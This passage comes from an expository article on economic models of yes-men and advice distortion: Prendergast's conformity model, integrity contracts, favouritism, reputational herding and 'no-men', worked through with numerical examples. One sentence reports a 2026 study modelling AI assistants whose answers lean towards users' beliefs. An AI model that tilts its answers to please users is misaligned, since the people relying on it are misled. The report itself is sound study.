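Prendergast also concluded that the wish to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. The valuation example fits this conclusion. The leader's own valuation gets half of the weight in her final estimate when the analyst is honest and five sixths when he conforms, and his finding gets the rest. Her valuation gains weight partly because she discounts his report and partly because the report already consists largely of her own opinion.

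She may also stop asking him. An honest report lowers her variance by 0.5, but a conforming one lowers it by only 0.17. If the time and cost of getting a report equal 0.3 on the same scale, she will consult an honest analyst but decide without a conforming one. To an outsider she might look like an autocrat who does not listen to her staff, but the firm's pay scheme has made their advice hardly worth getting.

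Handing over the decision helped with the division head who wanted a larger factory, but it does not help the leader here. If the analyst sets the price himself and the firm still judges him by how close he comes to the leader's valuation, he will choose 14 million. His choices would have an error variance of 1, the same as if she decided alone and worse than the 0.83 she gets by hearing him first and then deciding.

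### What the result depends on

The model requires that the firm be unable to base pay on the truth, but this can be a matter of degree. Suppose the leader gets some information about the company, with an error variance of 0.25, before she sets the analyst's pay. Her updated valuation will give that information four fifths of the weight and her original opinion one fifth. The analyst expects the new information to be around 12 million, his honest estimate, and still guesses that her original opinion is around 14 million. He reports 12.4 million instead of 14 million because he expects her to know more, though not the exact truth, when she judges him.

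Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find a similar condition for employees who compete for a promotion and make investment decisions themselves. These employees become yes-men when their supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. But a firm that runs such a contest may respond by making the prize larger, while Prendergast's firm may do better with no incentive pay at all. So even if economists agree about when people conform, they need to know how a firm rewards people before they can say whether it should strengthen or weaken its incentives.

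The leader also needs an informed opinion of her own to compare with the analyst's. If she knew only what everyone knows about the company, he could match her view by repeating common knowledge, and she could not judge how hard he had worked from how close their figures were. If she knew the company's value almost exactly, she would hardly need him. The problem is therefore worst for a leader who knows enough to judge her advisers but still needs them, which must be true of many leaders. She also has to form her opinion before she reads the report, because otherwise a persuasive but careless analyst could close the gap by moving her figure towards his.

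Without a hint about the leader's view, the analyst in the example reports his finding honestly however large the bonus is. With one, the leader cannot work out his finding from his report because she does not know which hint he received. Suppose he had got his figure of 16 million from a rough estimate that she had circulated, and she knew he had no other clue. He would still report 14 million, but she could calculate 3 × 14 − 2 × 16 = 10 and recover his finding exactly. She therefore loses less information when he relies on a vague public statement from her than when he relies on an impression picked up in a corridor, although both weaken his reason to work. If she states her exact figure, however, he will simply repeat it, and she will learn nothing about his finding.

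The model also has a worker who suffers no harm from misreporting. An analyst who would be ashamed to give a figure he didn't believe, or who would suffer if the purchase went wrong, would stay closer to 12. The firm also uses a simple contract, which compares one number from him with one number from her. Paying him on the corrected figure would change nothing, because in the example the gap between the recovered finding and her valuation is always three times the gap between his report and her valuation, so the same report minimises both. More elaborate contracts might do better, and this is where Ewerhart and Schmitz disagree with Prendergast.

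Prendergast's explanation centres on a direct reward for agreement, but others do not require one. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, call his theory conceptually close to their own model of AI assistants, in which answers can lean towards the user's beliefs even though agreement itself is not rewarded.

### Keeping the leader's opinion quiet

If hints cause the trouble, the leader has a good reason to keep her opinion to herself until the worker has reported. De Bettignies and Zabojnik show that she may want to do so even when the worker has no reason to conform. In their model, a manager may or may not have information about a project, and she asks a worker to find out more. The project goes ahead only if her final estimate is close enough to the truth, and the worker benefits only if it goes ahead. He therefore wants her to be right and reports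 what he believes.

A manager who shares what she knows affects how hard the worker tries in two opposite ways. Her information can encourage effort by making his work easier, since it can point him in the right direction and save him from rediscovering what she knows. But it also makes his effort matter less, because if her information is good, the project has a fair chance of going ahead whatever he does, and further work raises that chance by less. When her information does little to make his work easier, the second effect is stronger and she may prefer to pretend that she knows nothing.

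The worker knows that managers sometimes hide what they know, so he holds back some effort even when a manager truthfully tells him she has no information. If she could commit in advance to a policy on sharing, she would choose to share more often than she does when she decides case by case. De Bettignies and Zabojnik mention "open book" management, in which a firm shows its employees detailed financial records, as one possible form of this commitment. They also find that a manager with more precise information shares it less, since the worker would rely on it more.

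In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, a manager who stays silent loses something, because the worker may waste time on what she already knows. A leader among yes-men would have the same problem in practice, since she cannot brief an analyst properly without letting him guess what she thinks. But she has a stronger reason to stay silent, because a worker in Prendergast's model who learns her view exactly has no reason to find out anything, while one in de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model may do less work but still reports his findings honestly. Overcoming Bias concludes that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her estimate until the last possible moment, though real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs.

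## Objections to the 1993 model and contracts meant to restore honesty

When an analyst values a company for his leader, the firm uses his number both to help her decide what the company is worth and to set his pay. In their 2000 reply to Prendergast, Ewerhart and Schmitz showed that a firm can separate these two uses with what they call an integrity contract. Under this contract, the analyst makes the effort and reports his information truthfully, and the firm reaches the "first best", the result it could get if it could observe his effort and findings directly.

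### Asking two questions instead of one

Haita-Falah, Gerber and Lange (2015) explain in *The Agency of Politics and Science* that the contract has the worker report both his own signal and his best estimate of his superior's. His pay depends only on that estimate.

Suppose the analyst again finds a value of 10 million and has a hint that the leader's figure is 16 million. His best guess of her figure is still 14 million, and he reports it because that answer earns him money. His pay doesn't depend on what he reports as his own finding, so he has no reason to change it from 10 million. The leader averages his finding with her own valuation of 15 million, gets 12.5 million, and turns down the company that she bought when he gave her a single conforming number. The error variance of her estimate is now 0.50, which the simple contract could not achieve.

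The guess also gives him the same incentive to work as the simple contract did. The firm still has to deduct more than 12,000 for each unit of the squared gap to make careful work worthwhile for him.

This objection is correct in theory. A firm has to choose between effort and honesty when the worker must put everything he knows into one number, not merely because it evaluates him subjectively.

The honesty is fragile, however, because the analyst would earn the same whether he gave his finding as 14 million or 40 million. In this example, no payment that depends on the leader's opinion alone could do better. An analyst with a finding of 12 million and a hint of 15 million would also guess that the leader's figure is 14 million, with the same confidence, so a bet on her figure cannot distinguish him from the analyst who found 10 million. An analyst with ordinary scruples will give his true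 finding when he loses no money by doing so, but one who would rather not annoy the leader will give a figure nearer to hers.

Even a small chance of learning the truth would help. Suppose the firm can sometimes establish later what the company was worth, and adds a small bonus for an accurate valuation. The analyst would then report 12 million, his honest best estimate, along with his guess of 14 million for the leader's figure. Neither number is his finding, but they mix the finding and the hint in different proportions, so she can work it out:

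finding = 2 × 12 − 14 = 10

### What the contract demands of a firm

The leader has to record her own valuation honestly and before she sees the analyst's answers. If the deductions from his pay go back into her budget, she has a reason to lie, because misstating her figure by 1 million in either direction adds 1 to the average squared gap and saves her over 12,000. The firm can remove this incentive by sending the money elsewhere. The analyst also has to be able to bear the losses. About once in 70 reports, his guess will miss her figure by more than 2 million, which costs him at least 48,000.

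It is probably harder to stop an analyst's finding from affecting anything besides his pay, and pay was not what worried Golikov. An analyst who writes down a finding of 10 and a guess of 14 has told the leader in writing that he thinks she overvalues the company. If she remembers this when she next chooses someone to promote, he has a reason to move his finding toward her view, and the contract gives him no reward for resisting.

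Like the simple contract, the integrity contract also pays him to study the leader. If he learns her exact figure, he can collect full pay without valuing the company. He might honestly report whatever careless valuation he had made, but the leader would get no more from him than from an analyst on a flat salary. So even with this contract, she has to keep her opinion to herself if she wants him to work.

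Glover, in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, notes that even simple models of incentives can produce complicated optimal contracts. The integrity contract is fairly simple by comparison, since it requires only two numbers from the worker and one from the leader. Its difficulties come from what it leaves out, such as promotions, grudges and gossip.

A firm that can afford two experts may not need the leader's opinion to set their pay. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, finds that when nobody can verify the truth, each expert's pay should depend on both experts' reports. The best contract rewards an expert when his colleague reports something more extreme, rather than when the colleague confirms his report. Suppose everyone expected a value of 10 million beforehand, and this expectation is as precise as either expert's finding. An expert who reports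 13 million should be rewarded if his colleague reports 16 million, because combining a finding of 16 with an expectation of 10 makes 13 the best estimate of the truth. If the firm rewarded exact agreement instead, both experts would shade their reports towards 10 million, where they are more likely to match. Under the best contract, the experts gain nothing by guessing the leader's opinion, but they could still cheat by agreeing on their numbers in advance.

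The leader can also discourage misreporting by promising to disregard some of the advice she gets. In *On young Turks and yes men*, Häfner and Taylor (2022) study an adviser who researches how much to invest in a project. Here too, paying the adviser to do research gives her a reason to misreport it. The adviser reports the direction of her findings truthfully, but overstates their size for high-cost projects and understates it for low-cost ones. The best contract commits the leader to ignore extreme recommendations about high-cost projects and mild ones about low-cost projects. The mild ones are the "yes-man" recommendations of the title.

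### Paying for early bad news

After a run of failures, the film producer Samuel Goldwyn told his staff to say exactly what was wrong with him and MGM, "even if it means losing your job". Levitt and Snyder (1997) open *Is no news bad news?*, a paper on what a leader must give up to hear bad news in time, with this quotation. They think early warnings could have prevented many large trading losses at investment banks, including those that ruined Barings. In their model, a project manager chooses how hard to work, privately learns how likely the project is to succeed, and then reports to the leader. The firm eventually sees whether the project succeeded, so it can base his pay on the result.

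A manager loses nothing by giving an honest warning if the leader does nothing that changes or hides the result. The firm pays a bonus for success whatever the manager said beforehand, so he has no reason to conceal what he knows. The integrity contract relies on the same principle, since the worker's pay does not depend on what he says he found.

But a leader usually wants a warning so that she can act on it. If she cancels the project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, and the manager loses his chance of a bonus. An invented example shows why this makes honesty expensive:

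| What the manager learns about the project | Chance of success | How often he learns this if he works hard | How often if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Hopeless | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose the manager would work hard for an extra 3,600. If the leader never cancels anything, hard work raises the chance of success from 30% to 66%, so a bonus of 10,000 for success is enough to motivate him. The bonus costs the firm 6,600 on average.

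Now suppose the leader wants to cancel doubtful projects as well as hopeless ones. A manager with a doubtful project has a 40% chance of the bonus if he keeps quiet, so the firm must pay him 40% of the bonus to admit the problem. It must pay a manager with a hopeless project just as much, because he can call it doubtful, and once it is cancelled no one can tell the difference. A lazy manager, whose projects are hopeless half the time, now earns quite a lot from them. To make hard work worthwhile again, the firm has to raise the bonus to 18,000 and pay 7,200 for each cancelled project. Its average wage cost nearly doubles, to 12,600.

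The leader therefore pays the manager more for a warning than for an unannounced failure, but less than for success. Levitt and Snyder found that this holds in general, and that the leader can gain by promising not to cancel some projects she expects to lose money. If doubtful projects lose 10,000 each on average, letting them run costs her 3,000 for every project she starts but saves 6,000 in wages. The promise is hard to keep, because once she hears that a project is doubtful she will want to stop it. If she cannot commit herself, she may do best to stop asking for early warnings.

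The manager in this model hides bad news to protect his bonus, and would do so even if the leader already expected the project to fail, which means he is not quite a yes-man. But a leader who has launched a project usually hopes it will succeed, so a manager who wants to please her will keep quiet about the same problems as one who wants his bonus.

### Bosses who announce their opinions

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that bosses with yes-men tend to announce their opinions instead of hiding them, and also encourage their subordinates to talk to one another. Prendergast's model doesn't easily explain why bosses would defeat their own incentive scheme this way.

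Hanson suggests that bosses may want to show dominance, but he gives more space to the idea that most bosses have bosses of their own. A director who cannot value a company himself may judge a manager by whether her analysts agree with her. If their answers keep differing from hers, she looks incompetent, so she makes sure they know what she thinks. In the valuation example, the figure from an honest analyst who hasn't heard the leader's is typically 1.4 million away from it, although both are good at the job. If she tells him her figure, the gap disappears. A director who mistakes the match for two independent valuations will think better of them both.

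The director could probably find out what is going on without much work. Hanson replies that the director may not want to, since he may have appointed the manager and has to impress his own superiors. Even a chief executive has to satisfy investors, customers and suppliers. The manager therefore has reason to ask publicly for independent opinions while quietly discouraging them.

Haita-Falah and colleagues model a politician who has a favourite policy but faces voters who punish him for departing from scientific advice, so he pays a researcher to bend her report towards what he wants. Her concern for her academic reputation limits how far she will go. Suppose the evidence points to a value of 10 and the politician would like 16. He cares equally about getting his way, being right and matching the report, and she gives accuracy the same weight. In their model she then reports 11.2 and he chooses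 12.4. If voters ignored the report, she would report 10 and he would choose 13. The voters' demand for scientific support therefore makes the advice less honest but brings the policy slightly closer to the evidence. This politician buys agreement deliberately, whereas Prendergast's firm gets it as an unwanted result of paying for effort.

Hanson offers no data on how often bosses behave as he describes. One reader of his post replied that disagreeing with management had been more fashionable where they had worked, partly because technical staff liked to look cleverer than their bosses.

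A manager may also speak first to save the worker time. De Bettignies and Zabojnik weigh this benefit against his weaker reason to make an effort. Suppose that if the manager says nothing, the worker's research is as precise as her information, and each gets half the weight in her final estimate. If she briefs him and he relaxes until his research is only a quarter as precise as her information, four fifths of his report will be what she told him. If the briefing instead helps him make his research twice as precise as her information, his research will get two thirds of the weight in the final estimate, and the estimate will improve.

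When a manager has briefed a worker, she accepts his report unchanged because it already includes what she knows. To an outsider, she may seem to trust her staff. De Bettignies and Zabojnik separate the worker's "real authority", which he has when the manager accepts his report unchanged, from his "implicit authority", the weight his own opinion carries in the decision. Sharing information can increase his real authority while reducing his implicit authority.

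Saving time explains only some of the behaviour that puzzles Hanson. De Bettignies and Zabojnik assume that the worker can verify what the manager tells him, for example by checking the supporting documents. Those documents can save him a lot of work, but a manager who only announces that the company is worth 15 million saves him very little and gives him a figure to match. She would often do better to give him the documents without her conclusion.

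### Supervisors with favourites

Some supervisors simply like certain workers and want them to do well. Prendergast and Topel studied this problem in a model of favouritism that they published in 1996. The supervisor reports to the firm on a worker's performance, and the firm also makes a rough observation of its own. It pays the worker according to both. To discourage favouritism, it reduces the supervisor's pay when her report differs from what it observed, by λ/2 times the square of the difference. Her exaggeration in the worker's favour is then

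b = ητ / λ

Here η is how much she values an extra unit of his pay compared with her own, and τ is how much each point in her report adds to his pay. Suppose τ is 500, η is 0.2 and λ is 50. She exaggerates by 2 points, which raises his pay by 1,000. That raise is worth 200 to her, and she expects to lose 100 in penalties. A third point would be worth another 100 to her but would add 125 to her expected penalties.

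A supervisor whose pay depends on the firm's observation has to guess what the firm saw. Suppose she sees a performance of 110 when the firm expects 100. If her observation contains as much noise as there is real variation in talent, half of the 10-point difference is probably luck, so she expects the firm to have seen 105 and, favouritism aside, will report that. This is fine if the firm knows how she adjusts her reports, but she is now trying to match somebody else's view, as Prendergast's worker does. Prendergast and Topel warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men.

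They argue that firms will therefore limit the damage indirectly, by making pay less sensitive to performance, attaching wages to jobs instead of people, or allocating rewards by bureaucratic procedure. Under a seniority rule, the wrong person will sometimes be promoted, and everyone may know it at the time, but a supervisor can't change an employee's length of service to help a favourite.

The worker in this model cannot do anything to become a favourite. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, add a way for him to try. The manager declares her opinion on some issue, as a number between 0 and 1, and the worker then states his. On average, she likes him better the closer his stated opinion is to hers. Misstating his opinion has a cost for him, which is higher when he is also working hard. His best choice is a weighted average:

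stated opinion = (k × manager's opinion + (1 + c) × own opinion) / (k + 1 + c)

In the formula, c is the cost of the worker's effort and k is τ²/λ, where τ is the effect of the supervisor's report on his pay. If his opinion is 0.2, hers is 0.8, and k and c are both 1, he says 0.4. If the firm doubles τ, k rises to 4, and with the same effort he would say 0.6. The formula squares τ because a larger τ makes her exaggerate more and also makes each point of exaggeration worth more to him. So when a firm gives less weight to supervisors' appraisals to limit favouritism, it also reduces the reward for agreeing with them. The formula also implies that workers who make less effort conform more, and Rusinowska and Vergopoulos note that low performers in the laboratory experiment by Robin and colleagues did revise their opinions more.

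This result resembles Prendergast's, since the worker again reports something between his own view and his superior's, but the reason is different. Prendergast derives the reward for agreement from the firm's need to make people work, while Rusinowska and Vergopoulos assume that managers like people who agree with them. In their model, nobody uses the worker's opinion to make a decision, and the firm's profit is his effort and talent minus the wages it pays. Ingratiation makes him work less and, combined with favouritism, lowers the manager's pay, but under some conditions it can increase the firm's profit. The model helps to explain why people flatter their managers with agreement, but it doesn't show how much this worsens decisions.

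### Contests for promotion

Employees often want a promotion more than a bonus, and have to beat their colleagues to get it. In the contests Nyman and Cummins study, as in the valuation example, employees conform more when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and learns little afterwards. A supervisor who waits for the first sales figures before promoting anyone therefore gives employees less reason to agree with her than one who decides as soon as her staff have made their investments.

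Nyman and Cummins list several things a firm can do besides offering a larger raise. It can hold the contest among employees with similar tasks, whose findings are more closely related. The supervisor can then use one employee's decision as evidence about the facts facing another, and rely less on her prior beliefs. The firm can also have a committee judge the contest. If five members each have a typical error of 1 million, and their errors are independent, their average opinion is typically off by only about 0.45 million. An employee trying to guess that average has to think mostly about the truth. The benefit shrinks if one member persuades the others before they vote.

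Nyman and Cummins find that the firm can also reduce the problem by replacing the contest with an individual contract for each employee. If it keeps the contest, the danger of yes-men may lead it to set the incentives at zero, in which case employees may gather no information. It may instead make the incentives stronger than would otherwise be efficient, and employees may then spend more effort gathering information than the information is worth.

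## Advisers who want to look able or unbiased

A flat salary removes the bonus that tempts Prendergast's worker to match his superior's opinion, but his career still depends on how good others think he is. His superior will decide whether to consult him again, and other employers may ask about him. Economists use the term reputational concern for an adviser's wish to be thought able or unbiased, apart from any interest in the decision itself. From 1990 onwards they showed that this concern can produce yes-men in a firm that pays nothing for agreement. It can also lead advisers to contradict a leader when they privately think she is right.

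### Why agreement looks like ability

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains why people think better of sources that confirm what they already believe. It gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A sensible reader will probably conclude that the newspaper has made a mistake. Poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones, so a reader who is fairly sure of the truth should expect poor sources to contradict her more often too.

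Suppose a leader thinks there is a 55% chance that a rival is about to enter her market (A) and a 45% chance that it is not (B). She asks an adviser to find out. An able adviser sees the truth, while a weak one gets evidence that is right 60% of the time. The two types are equally common, and the adviser knows which he is but the leader does not. If all advisers reported honestly, a weak one would say A with probability 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 51%:

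| Report | How often an able adviser says it | How often a weak adviser says it | Leader's belief that he is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| B | 45% | 49% | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. After hearing A, for example, she puts the chance that he is able at 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.51), or 52%. She has not learned whether he was right, but he looks slightly better if he agrees with her. A weak adviser with evidence for B can therefore raise her estimate by about four percentage points by saying A instead of B.

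He can't do this every time. If weak advisers never said B, anyone who did would prove himself able, and they would all want to say it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, weak advisers misreport just often enough that both answers leave the same impression. If θ is the leader's probability for A and π is the weak adviser's accuracy, the share of his evidence for B that he misreports is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

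Here that is 0.04/0.49, or about 8%. A weak adviser then says A 55% of the time, as an able one does. The damage is slight, since a leader who follows the report is right 79.8% of the time instead of 80%.

The damage is slight partly because Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that able sources always report honestly. It would be much worse if advisers did not know how able they were. In the example, every adviser would then prefer to say A, including those who have seen that B is true, and the leader would learn nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) reach the same conclusion in *Professional Advice*, which also models experts who do not know their own ability, if the person judging them never gets any outside information about the truth.

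People do seem to judge sources in this way. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and "better done" when the results supported their own views. They also cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives, but fewer than 15% of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. Psychologists often take such findings as evidence that people enjoy having their views confirmed. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that perfectly rational readers could respond the same way, so the findings cannot show which explanation is right.

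A manager may also want his project, rather than himself, to look good. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, studied managers who care about the current share price and know more than the stock market does. Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that plan A is better than plan B, and the manager has evidence that is right 80% of the time. If his evidence favours B, there is a 63% chance that B is better. But if investors expected him to follow his evidence, they would be 90% sure he had chosen well if he chose A, and only 63% sure if he chose B. To keep the share price up, he therefore chooses A whatever his evidence favours. Investors who understand this learn nothing from his choice, so they still think there is a 70% chance that he has the better plan. That chance would have been 80% if he had followed his evidence.

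Brandenburger and Polak found that the market's opinion can prevail however many informed firms face a similar decision. An observer who saw them all choose the same plan might take this for strong evidence in its favour.

### When the truth comes out later

Investors set today's share price before anyone knows how the plan will turn out. A leader may have more time to judge her adviser, which changes what he gains by agreeing with her.

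In the example of the rival firm, able advisers are never wrong, so a wrong report exposes the adviser as weak if the truth comes out. If the truth shows that the report was correct, the leader's estimate of the chance that the adviser is able rises to 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. A weak adviser with evidence for B thinks B is 55% likely to be true, even after allowing for the leader's opinion. If he knew that the truth would come out, he would expect the leader's estimate to average 34.4% if he said B and 28.1% if he said A.

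Honesty therefore gains him 6.38 points if the truth comes out and costs him 4.01 points if it does not. If his rewards rise in proportion to his reputation, and m is the probability that the truth comes out, he is honest when

m × 6.38 ≥ (1 − m) × 4.01, which gives m ≥ 0.39

In this example, a weak adviser reports honestly if the probability that the truth comes out is above about 39%, so the leader does not have to check every report. Below that level, he misreports some of his evidence for B, and does so more often as the truth becomes less likely to emerge. Gentzkow and Shapiro proved that such a threshold exists in their model for any prior opinion that favours A but is weaker than the weak source's evidence.

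Gentzkow and Shapiro use forecasting as evidence that sources are less likely to tell people what they hope to hear when mistakes soon become obvious. American weather forecasters face an audience with strong expectations and learn the next day whether they were right. When they give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. This is not conclusive, because people also act on weather forecasts and so have good reason to want accurate ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors, whose readers have strong loyalties but little at stake in the predictions. Between 1994 and 2000, allowing for the betting odds, the editors picked one local team, the Giants, more often than the average team and the other, the Jets, less often. Two teams provide only thin evidence, but the results do suggest that quick feedback limits this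 bias.

Another adviser can also expose a false report. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that competing news outlets reduce bias if they learn the truth afterwards and have their own reputations to protect. But if one owner controls them all and they share a reputation, they confirm the first report even if it is false. A leader who asks for a second opinion from the same department may have this problem, since the second adviser knows that contradicting the first would embarrass both advisers.

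A divided audience also encourages honesty. Suppose half of an adviser's audience thinks A is 55% likely and the other half thinks B is 55% likely. Whatever he says, half will rate him at 52% and half at 48%, so he gains nothing by slanting his report. Even a small chance that the truth will come out then gives him a reason to be honest.

### Copying the first speaker

Managers may copy one another even when they know that the outcome will become public. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave the first formal account of how concern for reputation could cause this. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Some managers are smart and some are not, but none knows which he is. Scharfstein and Stein's central assumption is that smart managers tend to see the same evidence, and so make the same mistakes.

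Suppose success and failure are equally likely and half of all managers are smart. The smart ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. The first manager invests, which shows that his evidence was good. The second manager's evidence is bad. If the labour market expects him to follow his own evidence, this is how likely it will think he is to be smart:

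| What the second manager does | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Holds back | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely. He invests because people's estimate of the chance that he is smart, averaged over the two outcomes, is much higher if he does. If he copies the first manager and both fail, people can blame the bad luck that would have misled two smart managers. If he had invested alone and failed, they would have put the chance that he was smart at only 13%. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls this advantage "share the blame".

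Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would not copy one another if smart managers made independent mistakes. In the example, the second manager's average would then be 45% whether he invested or not, so he would have no reason to ignore his evidence. In a comment under the same title, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that in this symmetric case the tie occurs only when success and failure are equally likely beforehand. If the initial chance of success is 55%, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the second manager still puts the chance at 55%, so he invests because that is more likely to make him look right.

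Copying can lose shareholders money. If success earns 10 million and failure costs 15 million, an investment with a 55% chance of success loses 1.25 million on average. The second manager makes it anyway, because his reputation depends on how often he is right, not on how much money he makes or loses. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that in a longer line of managers with independent evidence, copying is certain to begin eventually, whatever people believed at first.

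Scharfstein and Stein applied their idea to decisions within firms as well as to the stock market. If a leader speaks first in a meeting and her staff think she is well informed, she is in the position of the first manager in their model, and her staff have reason to repeat what she says. She would do better to collect opinions in writing, or at least to hear first from the people with least to lose. A model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* also implies that people with high reputations copy less, because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome does them less harm.

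### Experts who can only say "more" or "less"

An adviser who knows that the leader will learn the truth may still conform if the leader's opinion is strong enough. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts whose evaluators always find out what was true. Suppose that the advisers in the example of the rival firm do not know whether they are able or weak, and that their evidence is right 80% of the time on average. As long as the leader gives A a probability between 20% and 80%, each adviser does best by reporting what he found. If she is 90% sure of A, an adviser with evidence for B still thinks A is 69% likely, so he says A. She then learns nothing from him, although his evidence would have lowered her probability from 90% to 69% and might have changed her decision.

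When the answer is a number instead of A or B, the expert can almost never be fully honest. In the earlier example, an engineer finds that a project will cost 16 million, the leader expects 10 million, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The engineer's best guess is therefore 13 million. He knows that the leader will eventually compare his stated finding with the actual cost, so if she believed whatever he told her, he would claim to have found 13 million. She would then average that figure with her own 10 million, counting her opinion twice, and arrive at 11.5 million instead of 13 million. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that experts fear an extreme figure will make them look poorly informed.

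A leader who knows this will not take the 13 at face value, and the engineer knows that she won't. Like the division head who wanted a bigger factory, the engineer can credibly give only vague advice, in this case that the cost is above or below what she expected. *Professional Advice* analyses a related model in which an expert can never credibly send more than two messages, so he can convey the direction of his evidence but not its strength.

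If the errors follow a bell curve, a leader who hears "more than 10 million" will raise her estimate to about 11.1 million, whether the engineer found 10.5 or 16 million. The vague message still gives her 64% of the reduction in error variance that his exact finding would. It doesn't mislead her on average, but she loses most when his finding is surprising.

Competition between experts does not necessarily make them more precise. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when experts care about their standing relative to each other, it changes nothing if their errors are independent and their rewards take a standard form. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) used a different model in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* and found that two rivals can both report everything they know if they start with the same reputation.

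### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

The advisers discussed so far want to look able. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who wants exactly what the leader wants but knows that the leader suspects him of bias. Morris mentions a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism, and did not want people to think he was.

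Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on a new missile, which is equally likely to be good or bad. An analyst has evidence that is right three times out of four. She thinks he is as likely to be in the manufacturer's pay as to be honest. A corrupt analyst who cares only about the present sale will always praise the missile. If honest analysts tell the truth, this is what happens to her belief that he is honest, which starts at 50%:

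| What the analyst says | Missile turns out good | Missile turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| Praises it | 43% | 20% |
| Criticises it | 100% | 100% |

An honest analyst damages his reputation by praising the missile and improves it by criticising the missile, whether or not he turns out to be right. He can care about this without being vain, because if the leader thinks he is corrupt, she will discount his advice on the next missile, and he wants her to get that decision right too.

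The adviser needs a strong reason to lie, because a false criticism now leads to a bad decision that he also regrets. With these numbers, and if losses grow with the square of the minister's mistake, he lies only if the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. An adviser who expects to be useful for many years might well think his later advice matters that much.

If enough honest analysts criticise a good missile to look unbiased, the lie defeats its own purpose. Criticism becomes weaker evidence of the missile's quality, so a corrupt analyst loses less by criticising it too. He also has more to fear from being one of the few who praise it. Morris proved that when the future matters enough, the minister learns nothing about the missile or the analyst.

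Morris's result applies to judgements that nobody can document, since an analyst who can prove what he found does not have this difficulty. It also depends on the minister suspecting bias in only one direction. If the minister thought the analyst was equally likely to be working for the manufacturer or for its rival, the analyst could safely tell the truth when he had only two possible answers to give.

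This adviser leans against the missile whatever the minister thinks of it, so he will look like a yes-man if she already dislikes it and brave if she likes it. If she suspects him of being a yes-man, agreeing with her damages his reputation, which gives an honest adviser a reason to disagree with her when she is right.

The leader's suspicion also has benefits. Morris notes that a corrupt adviser may moderate his advice to protect his reputation, and that she may learn whom to trust. According to *Good Lies* (2019), if biased advisers tell most of the lies, a leader who cares enough about later decisions may be better off when some advisers lie now, because their lies reveal their bias. Xu (2011), in *Reputational Concern with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, lets the adviser decide whether to gather better evidence. An honest adviser does so only if he cares moderately about his reputation.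 If he cares too little, the evidence is not worth gathering, and if he cares too much, it won't change his advice. A small chance that advisers are biased can therefore help the leader, because it gives honest ones a reason to do better research.

### No-men

An adviser who knows that his evidence is good may want to show it by disagreeing with his superior. Kim and Ryu call such advisers "no-men" and show that disobedience can signal high ability when only the adviser knows how accurate his information is. The signal works because his superior can see that he was confident enough to contradict her.

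Suppose the leader is 80% sure that A is true rather than B, and will eventually learn the truth. An able adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time and a weak adviser's 60% of the time, and each adviser knows which kind he is. If both have evidence for B, the able adviser thinks B is 69% likely and the weak one thinks it is 27% likely. If advisers always named the option they thought more likely, only able ones would ever say B, so saying B would prove an adviser able even if B turned out to be false.

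Weak advisers would therefore start saying B too. In equilibrium, a weak adviser with evidence for B says B about 55% of the time, even though he thinks the leader is probably right. He does not always say B, because the more often weak advisers say it, the less it impresses the leader, especially when B turns out to be false.

How an adviser is tempted to distort his advice also depends on whether the leader asks for his best estimate or his raw finding. In the cost example, where the leader expects 10 million, the engineer's best estimate was 14.8 million when his evidence was much better than hers and 11.2 million when it was much worse. A best estimate far from her figure therefore suggests that he has good evidence, so an engineer with poor evidence is tempted to exaggerate the difference. Ottaviani and Sørensen confirmed this in *Reputational cheap talk* for experts who know their own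 ability. If the leader expects to hear the raw finding, the same experts are tempted to move it towards her opinion.

A leader who expects advisers to exaggerate allows for it, so these temptations do not translate directly into what she hears. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that experts cannot all mislead her in the same direction. In their examples, the more able experts more often sound closer to her opinion than they are, because they have to use the same few messages as less able experts with milder views.

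The direction in which an adviser is tempted to lean depends on what he wants to prove and what he knows about himself:

| What he wants the leader to think | Circumstances | Where he is tempted to lean |
|---|---|---|
| That he is able | He does not know how good his evidence is | Towards her opinion |
| That he is able | He knows, and she expects his raw finding | Towards her opinion, but less if he is able |
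| That he is able | He knows, and she expects his best estimate | Away from her opinion |
| That he is unbiased | She suspects a bias in one direction | Away from the suspected bias, whatever her opinion |

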